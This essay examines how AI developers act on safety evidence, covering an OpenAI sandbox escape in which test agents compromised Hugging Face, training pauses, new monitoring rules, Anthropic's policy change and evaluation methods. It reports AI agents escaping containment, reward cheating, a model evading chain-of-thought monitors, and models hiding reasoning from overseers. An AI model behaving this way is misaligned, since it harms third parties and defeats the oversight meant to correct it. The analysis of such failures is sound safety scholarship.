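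Lifland called Anthropic's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter. Six weeks at one company is tiny compared with that, but it may still be worth having if Anthropic uses the time to make its weights harder to steal.

### Has a bad test result stopped anyone from building a capability?

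A sceptic can argue that these decisions changed only when models were released and with what safeguards, since neither company gave up a kind of ability because of a test. Opus 4 went on sale with filters. The public got a model of Mythos's class within three months, and a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra within two. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more capable than the other model involved in the breach and was the first model it released to the public that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

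The timing of tests partly explains this. A developer runs its main evaluations on a model it has already trained, so the results come too late to affect whether it builds that model. They could lead the developer not to train the next model, but by then its managers know roughly how to build it and expect rivals to build a similar one.

Developers would reply that they never promised to give up capabilities. Their frameworks mostly say that safeguards must be ready before release. Another WaveSpeedAI article quotes Anthropic as saying of Mythos Preview that its "eventual goal" was to let users deploy models of that class safely. On this account, Fable 5's release in June followed the plan. The organisations in Glasswing had a head start in repairing their software, and the public received a model that refuses to help break into computer systems.

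The sceptic is right about what the companies built, but who can use a capability also matters. A criminal who wants to attack a hospital gets less help from Fable 5.1 than from Mythos 5.1, if the safeguards work. Nobody outside OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra working in their email account in October.

The developers' account would be more convincing if a company had withheld a model for a year because its safeguards kept failing, while a rival sold something similar. Neither company's holds on general release lasted long enough to test the account in this way. Outsiders also have to trust the companies about why the holds began and ended. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that OpenAI was right to stop the release but that such choices should not rest solely on a company's voluntary process. Barez also warned that training a model to do better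 on the tests it failed does not necessarily fix the underlying problem.

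## Why did OpenAI pause training in August 2026, and why did it resume?

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Unlike holding back a finished model, pausing training also delays later models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety concerns. Within three weeks, its managers had learned that one of its research models had broken into another company's systems and that tests of an upcoming model, Astra, suggested it might be exceptionally good at hacking. OpenAI has given several explanations for the pause, and they don't quite agree.

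### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran the tests in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. Some agents (copies of a model working by themselves) got stuck and looked for the answers elsewhere. They reached the internet and, without any person telling them to, compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never planned to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

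Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same event.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. After an outage in early July, engineers closed the weaknesses they had found. They restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

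### From the first stops to the release

The pause that OpenAI announced in August was one of several stops, which began almost a month earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Linked its models to the break-in, stopped the ExploitGym tests and cut research systems' access to the internet |
| 23–25 July | Shut down the research model's family, then all training and use of the model and its derivatives |
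| 5 August | Told a security conference that it was slowing research to improve security |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that lacked stricter controls |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold |
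| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success, was a sensible stage to pause after the break-in. OpenAI's researchers reviewed a run that had helped produce the research model and found that elaborate cheating had become more common as the run went on, and that the training had rewarded it.

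### Which evidence caused the pause?

OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives no start date for the pause. If two weeks had passed since it began, the pause started no later than about 4 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the company's conclusion about Astra to the night of 6 August, so that conclusion can't have started the pause. Early test results might have contributed, because OpenAI based the conclusion on evaluations from "the past few days", but the break-in had been known for two weeks.

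OpenAI's statements mostly suggest that the Hugging Face incident was a reason for the pause. Its 18 August announcement gave both the incident and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI told reporters that day that the new safeguards, as distinct from the pause, were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had underscored their urgency. On 26 August it listed the delay to its frontier training runs among its responses to the incident. On 1 September it wrote that it had paused training "after" the incident to harden its training infrastructure.

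The later statements deserve more weight because they amount to an admission that OpenAI lost control of an experiment.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered a third explanation. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a Chinese business-news article by 杨, reports that he told the press no single decisive event lay behind the slowdown, which followed from many research observations showing misalignment of varying degrees. That may describe how his own view changed, which would be conceptual use. But OpenAI's staff had seen agents escape their limits in May and June, and training continued. By 20 July, a victim outside the company had gone public. The leaders who handled the early July outage also hadn't understood what the agents were doing, so the earlier observations may have failed to cause a pause because they never reached the right people.

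The list of what stopped helps separate the effects of the two pieces of evidence. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. This pause applied to frontier models in general, so a finding about Astra can't explain it. After 7 August, OpenAI added rules specific to Astra, including monitoring whenever the model used tools, even outside training and testing. The break-in can't easily explain these rules, because Astra had not taken part in it but got stricter rules than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had. Either piece of evidence could have justified pausing the large run, since it was meant to train future versions of Astra.

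OpenAI's Preparedness Framework plausibly explains the rules specific to Astra. Axios reported on 7 August that Astra's development slowed because of the framework, which calls for a halt at the Critical level. The framework does not explain the two-week pause well, because the pause began before OpenAI thought the Critical threshold might apply.

The incident and the test result also had a common cause, since OpenAI's models were rapidly getting better at hacking. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But according to OpenAI's technical report, a model from the same family, with different later training, gained administrator access to OpenAI's own research systems in July. Managers who knew this had reason to worry about Astra before its test results came in.

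Outside pressure is the main rival explanation. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the industry's demands in July. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, reports that by 10 August members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed their own security incidents. Such pressure can't explain the first stops, because OpenAI made them on 20 July, the day before it told the public that its models were responsible. It might have influenced the pause in training, but a company that pauses to impress the public would normally announce the pause when it starts, and OpenAI waited two weeks.

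### What OpenAI changed

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident in July, it warned that its emergency controls came "at the cost of research velocity". In August it turned those controls into lasting requirements. Model-written code must now run in more strongly isolated environments. Engineers also removed services that many experiments had shared, and separated risky work from the internet so that a single breach would not be enough to reach it.

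OpenAI made larger changes to its monitoring. It already had programs that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but they did not cover the tests in which the break-in happened. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. Simple detectors run constantly and pass suspicious activity to more powerful systems, which are supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to stop the work.

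OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The company could have chosen something cheaper if it only wanted to look careful. Its investigation of the hack also required computing, which experts told Fortune in early August had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

OpenAI's researchers used what they learned from the investigation to make their monitors better at spotting behaviour like that of the agents that breached Hugging Face. OpenAI calculated that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but it is much easier to design monitoring that catches a known attack than monitoring that catches a new one.

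The company also built new tests of how Astra behaves. In the one modelled on the Hugging Face breach, Astra never went beyond its authorised target. In another, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked its action.

OpenAI released Astra with limits on its use for hacking. It first gave a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced abilities, and planned to extend this access to people who defend computer systems. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) also recorded that access was initially restricted to selected organisations. When OpenAI tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters to catch the roughly one in twelve attempts that Astra did not refuse.

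### What justified the restart?

On 18 August OpenAI said it would run smaller training experiments, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of good behaviour before starting the large run. The run was still on hold on 26 August and resumed two days later. In a one-sentence explanation, OpenAI said it had restarted the run after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. It did not say which results led to the decision. Some smaller experimental runs and some other research remained on hold in late August.

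The evidence about Astra's abilities had meanwhile become more worrying. The model scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some answers had leaked into its training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In work led by human experts, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. These results led OpenAI to replace "cannot rule out" with a definite Critical rating. The case for continuing therefore depended entirely on the safeguards and the model's behaviour.

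Astra's behaviour had improved, but the model had also become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. When testers told Astra to hide what it was doing, it sometimes evaded the internal monitors. Monitors that could see its actions as well as its reasoning usually did much better. The UK AI Security Institute also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but the institute had limited time and could not finish testing the model as an agent.

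OpenAI argued that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break the rules, and that most of the evasion occurred when testers had asked for it. That is a reasonable argument for releasing Astra, but a weaker one for the large run, which was training later versions that nobody could yet test. In a 9 September update to the system card, OpenAI cautioned that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

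### Who judged the evidence?

According to OpenAI's technical report, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the company's response to the incident. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra, but OpenAI's account of the restart mentions no outside approval. OpenAI was still planning to clarify who could approve a restart after such an incident when it published the technical report, two days before the run resumed.

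eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its framework while its largest run was on hold. 杨 reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said some of the new protections went beyond the existing framework. So OpenAI was not loosening its rules to restart the run. But it wrote the new requirements during the pause and then decided for itself that it had met them. Outsiders could compare Astra's release with a published standard, but they had no such standard for the restart.

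### A rule that worked, or a company judging itself?

Supporters of OpenAI's framework can point out that it described a dangerous level of hacking ability years before any model came close. When test results suggested that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI acted without waiting for proof and told the public the next day. It then restricted work on the model, strengthened the safeguards, and limited access to the most dangerous abilities. It also published some unflattering results, such as its declining ability to monitor Astra.

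A critic would reply that the framework did not stop training when it mattered most. The pause began before OpenAI applied the Critical level to Astra, and the large run resumed four days before the company confirmed the rating. OpenAI itself decided when the evidence was strong enough for a formal rating, which safeguards were adequate, and when to resume. It also had a product to sell, which it released 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the danger.

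Both descriptions fit the dates, but they apply to different decisions. The framework probably shaped how OpenAI handled Astra, because the company singled out that model even though it had not been involved in the break-in. The wider pause looks more like a response to an accident, and managers improvised its terms. The release date alone doesn't show that the managers judged badly, since many engineers may be able to fix a problem in four weeks.

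Later events make the restart look less secure. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September over its behaviour, so internal tests could still stop a release. But SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, says OpenAI again halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models on 20 September, just over three weeks after the restart, because a model had again escaped its test environment and reached the internet. If that model was running under the August controls, they had failed at their main purpose.

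## Why do developers set some findings aside?

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of evidence that the model behaved badly. It had faced a smaller version of the same choice in April 2025, when some of its testers felt that an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, was behaving oddly. OpenAI released that update anyway. Managers who discount a warning aren't always careless. Many warnings turn out to be wrong, so it is fairer to judge managers by what they knew at the time than by what happened next.

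### GPT-4o: uneasy testers and happy users

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

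OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence that managers had before the launch. Automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other people's, and those users seemed to like it. But some of the experts who chat with every model before launch had indicated that this one "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The managers decided to launch because of the users' positive reactions, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was to let the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the experts.

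The managers had some excuse, because a vague feeling is hard to weigh against numbers. OpenAI also hasn't said how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they had doubts about every second update, a company that always listened to them would hold back half its updates.

But the A/B tests were much weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests measured success with the same kind of rating. Since people often enjoy flattery, a sycophantic model and a better one would probably both score well.

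Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 percent of updates have a serious behaviour problem, and that testers feel uneasy about half of the bad updates but only a fifth of the good ones. Their unease about an update then raises the probability of a problem from 10 percent to about 22 percent. If users like 80 percent of both the bad and the good updates, their approval doesn't change that probability. Managers who find the approval reassuring are making a mistake they could have spotted before the launch.

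Waiting would also have done little harm, because the update was one in a series of adjustments to the model's personality and helpfulness. A few more days of testing might have shown what was bothering the experts. So even given only what OpenAI knew then, the experts' unease probably justified a delay.

OpenAI's review process made a delay less likely. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception mainly tracked progress. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when it couldn't measure the problem precisely and the A/B tests looked good. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise, but in that case OpenAI had poor test scores to act on. It is unclear whether a few testers' unease would now be enough to stop a launch.

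### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company can also change the rule that would have forced it to act on a finding. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

If a future test shows that a model has crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy no longer obliges Anthropic to stop until it has adequate protections. Anthropic did not ignore a particular test result in making this change, and it kept the safeguards it already had.

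Competition was one of Anthropic's main reasons. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others continue, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

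Developers also set some findings aside because the measurements were weak. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it announced the new version. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

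Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. GovAI mentions another justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The difficulty of measuring a model's abilities only partly justifies dropping the pause. As Anthropic says, ambiguous tests make it hard to convince rivals and governments. But in May 2025, uncertainty about Claude Opus 4's abilities was enough for the company to add safeguards to the model. A company can therefore restrain itself without conclusive tests, and the argument for dropping the pause depends mostly on competition and cost.

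Anthropic's old policy set strict requirements but already let the company lower them if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. GovAI explains that under version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts with looser requirements and tightens them if others tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor who is close has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither condition holds if a competitor is close and has not contained that risk.

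In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, whom the post quotes, recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company held accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz worried that rivals' behaviour would become an excuse to release almost anything. Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, and that the new commitments still mattered to some extent because outsiders could verify more of them.

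Anthropic replaced the pause with a promise to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether their benefits justify those risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on a comparison with rivals. GovAI concluded that it was better to be honest than to retain a promise the company would not keep, but it expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

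Whether the change was reasonable depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep the old promise. If it would have paused, it gave up a valuable safeguard because of a situation it had only predicted. If it would instead have used the exception or rewritten the policy at the last minute, the public lost little and got an earlier warning. Anthropic has since withheld Mythos Preview from the public and postponed training its next model, so it can still restrain itself without the old rule. Mowshowitz promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but a six-week delay may be too short to count.

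OpenAI's framework also has an exception for rivals' behaviour, and this exception had drawn criticism by April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It is narrower than Anthropic's change, which Anthropic made without waiting for a rival to act. Before using the exception, OpenAI must confirm that a rival has a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, and it must announce any adjustment.

But a rival's release can also influence OpenAI without any announcement. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it may consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards than it would have a year earlier, without formally using the exception. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026,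 so these provisions may not last.

### Scores without a danger line

If nobody has said what result would be alarming, managers can treat almost any score as acceptable. In 2025 critics made this complaint about the safety reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published for their models. The companies reported scores, some of them high, and concluded that the models were safe enough to release, but mostly did not explain how the scores supported that conclusion.

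OpenAI reported results from four biology tests of its o3 model. The model did so well on one that OpenAI thought the test was losing its usefulness, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not say what score would have shown that they could already do so. DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human performance.

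The critics also thought that poor testing made models look weaker than they were. DeepMind's score on a test of AI research skills rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Other researchers used better methods to raise a model's score from 5 percent to 100 percent on one set of hacking tasks that Meta had used. The critics thought Meta's tests could not have shown that its model was safe, though they didn't think the model was dangerous.

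A low score can also have two quite different causes, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out. The model may not know how to do something dangerous, or it may know and refuse. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 3 of 100 questions about making a pathogen more infectious. If it answers only 5 without its safeguards, someone who gets past them gains little. If it answers 85, public safety depends on the safeguards holding. Bowen and colleagues therefore want companies to test each model both with and without safeguards, and they describe what each combination of results would imply:

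| Without safeguards | With safeguards, it reliably refuses | With safeguards, it often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities found | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | May be safe to release, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous abilities found | May be safe on the developer's own servers, with restrictions | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

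Bowen and colleagues surveyed what companies published and found that few reported both what a model could do when it rarely refused and how well the finished version resisted misuse. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic reported only the first. Google reported dangerous abilities in Gemini 1.5 only with the safeguards on, although customers could easily remove them by retraining the model on any data they liked. Outside testers also mostly worked with finished versions, possibly because companies gave them nothing else.

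Publishing both results still doesn't settle how high a score is too high. Companies have a reasonable argument against fixing that number long in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified beforehand, because they might miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and because its most accurate tests changed often. It instead asked for a positive argument that a model was far enough below a threshold. That rule later led it to put stronger safeguards on Opus 4, so flexible judgement can make a company more cautious.

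Companies also have good reason to keep some details of biological tests secret. But a week before a test, they could still write down which result would change their minds, and show the note to a government tester if publishing it would be unsafe. Without such a note, managers who see a high score can decide that the test was too easy, perhaps without noticing that they have changed their standard. Not writing one was therefore hard to justify even in 2025, when the tests were new.

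OpenAI has since moved towards requiring more explicit arguments, at least for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those the aviation and nuclear industries use, but OpenAI described that as an aspiration.

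### Can anyone trust a test that the model recognises?

Even a clear danger threshold is little use if managers don't believe the test results. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, so a good result can be falsely reassuring. Managers can also dismiss a bad result by arguing that the test was artificial and no customer would ever create such a situation.

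In a July 2026 study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a more realistic kind of test. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after its release.

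The researchers then compared the forecasts with real conversations. They studied four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had updated their method after the model came out. For the earlier releases, they made the forecasts retrospectively, when OpenAI could already observe the models' behaviour.

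They also compared the simulation with an existing OpenAI test made up of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 12 times, while the difficult prompts did so 7 times, about as well as chance. Models also showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in the simulation as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

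The simulation predicted exact rates less well, with forecasts generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and real use, such as tools that behaved differently. Engineers may be able to reduce these differences.

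The main forecasts cover only part of what OpenAI's models do. The researchers left out business customers, software developers using the API, and conversations with attached files, and each forecast is for a single reply. They had some promising results with simulated tools for agents, but an agent's work is harder to reproduce because it depends on the state of other systems.

A random sample will also usually miss very rare events. If a model gives someone serious help with a weapon in one conversation in a million, a sample of 100,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of including none of those conversations. Williams and colleagues agree that developers still need tests designed to provoke rare and severe failures.

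Developers were therefore right to doubt that the difficult prompts showed how models behave in everyday use. But if a difficult prompt gets a model to do something dangerous, an attacker could use a similar one, however unusual the situation. Under OpenAI's framework, when a model may be hiding its abilities, testers should either find a method that overcomes the problem or assume a high estimate of what the model can do. Doubts about a reassuring test result then lead to stronger safeguards.

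### Employees' fears about unreleased models

Some evidence never becomes a test result. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described a growing fear to Axios, saying that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

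These sources said the models were difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. The most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits first.

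An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a model to improve security, apparently the same delay that Amodei announced six days later. Anthropic had already decided on the delay when Axios published the article, so the article can't have caused it, but Amodei may have heard the same worries earlier from inside the company.

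Anthropic and OpenAI both give staff formal ways to raise concerns. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, employees can report possible violations anonymously. The company must investigate and protect employees who report from retaliation, and the board receives an update every quarter. Any OpenAI employee can report a possible violation of the company's framework or a problem with how the company applies it, and can ask for a summary of test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

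These channels mainly serve people who think the company is breaking its own rules. An engineer who believes a model is too dangerous even though it has passed every required test has no violation to report. The engineer can tell a manager, but neither document requires anyone to answer the concern before the company releases the model.

It is hard to tell from the Axios report whether executives were wrong to discount these fears. The sources were anonymous, frightened employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones, and the article doesn't give the number of colleagues who disagreed with the sources. Executives may also have listened and reached a different conclusion. The companies had not released the models in question, so on that point they had so far done what the worried employees wanted.

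OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face breach is better evidence that staff warnings can get lost. Staff had noticed agents escaping their limits in May and June 2026, but OpenAI was still running the hacking tests when the agents broke into another company. Because those observations were specific and the company could easily have paused the tests while someone investigated, setting them aside was much harder to defend than doubting a general fear about future models.

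OpenAI has since created another way for concerns to reach people outside the chain of command. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published eight days before the Axios report, named four outside groups that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules that cover discussions with employees. An assessor who hears the same worry from ten engineers can look for evidence and may be able to publish it. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, however, its leadership still decides whether to release the model.

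## When do harms to users change products and laws?

When a product already on sale hurts someone, the evidence can reach journalists, courts and legislators without the company's help. By contrast, the employees who told Axios about their fears in November 2026 were describing models that nobody outside the companies could use. Two kinds of harm have led to quicker and much stronger responses than most recorded AI incidents: chatbot conversations with young people who later killed themselves, and sexualised images that users of the chatbot Grok made of real people.

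### Why most disasters bring attention without reform

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland, the scholar most associated with the idea, studied the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Focusing events can reveal policy failures, mobilise the people affected and open a "window of opportunity" for change, though their effects vary by time and subject, according to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*. In a later conference paper, Birkland describes how an event helps advocates of a policy argue for it more effectively.

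A harmful event is rarely enough to bring about reform. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Brookings, 2026) describes the political scientist John Kingdon's model, in which reform depends on three "streams": policymakers recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and political conditions are favourable. A disaster helps mainly with the first. If no proposal is ready, or powerful groups oppose those that are, public attention may fade before anything passes.

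American oil-spill law fits this model. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. In August 1990, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which drew on stalled proposals from those years. Hurricanes do far more damage but tend to lead to relief money instead of stricter building rules, partly because few organised groups demand such rules between storms.

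### Near misses can make people less careful

Experiments suggest that people often treat a narrow escape as good news rather than as a warning. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failed one, or one that only chance had saved from failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and significantly differently from the one whose mission failed.

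In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley told only some participants about earlier near misses, then asked all of them to choose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who had been told about the near misses were more likely to choose the riskier one.

Escaping harm is sometimes a good reason to feel safer. Suppose an engineer thinks a part is equally likely to have a 5 percent or a 40 percent chance of failing on each flight. After one flight without a failure, the engineer should lower the probability that the part is the more dangerous kind from 50 percent to about 39 percent. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that such updating didn't explain their results. People felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely.

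The same effect appeared in experiments on floods and hurricanes. According to a Newswise release on a 2011 study, people who had escaped flood damage by chance chose less insurance, and those who had escaped a hurricane were less willing to evacuate for the next one. Risk experts made the same mistake as the general public.

How people respond to a near miss depends on how they understand it. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley told some participants about an earlier near miss that had done no harm and others about one with obvious bad consequences. Only the harmless near miss made people less likely to protect themselves than those who had heard of no near miss. It also made them more optimistic in general, which helped explain their choices.

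These were mostly choices about imagined situations, and real behaviour may differ. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, describes a study of people in South Carolina who evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which then missed them. The unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on their decisions about Hurricane Fran later that year.

The research suggests that when an agent escapes its test environment without hurting anybody, managers at AI developers may end up more relaxed than they should be. That may be part of why OpenAI continued its hacking tests after the early escapes that preceded the Hugging Face breach. A report on such an escape would probably have more effect if it described both what the agent did and what it could have reached.

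### Chatbots and self-harm

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Character.AI responded with modest changes, such as directing users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech.

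In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over their son's death that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged Raine's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help. On the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It announced parental controls a week later and introduced them at the end of September. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off some features, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

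Given the timing, the lawsuit probably led OpenAI to add the parental controls, or at least to add them sooner. Some of this work began before the suit, since OpenAI had said in early August that it was working on better ways to detect distress. OpenAI also gave up little by adding the controls. They help least in families where nobody knows there is a problem, because a parent has to set them up and the teenager has to agree. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages and applying stricter settings to accounts that seemed to belong to minors, which doesn't depend on parents.

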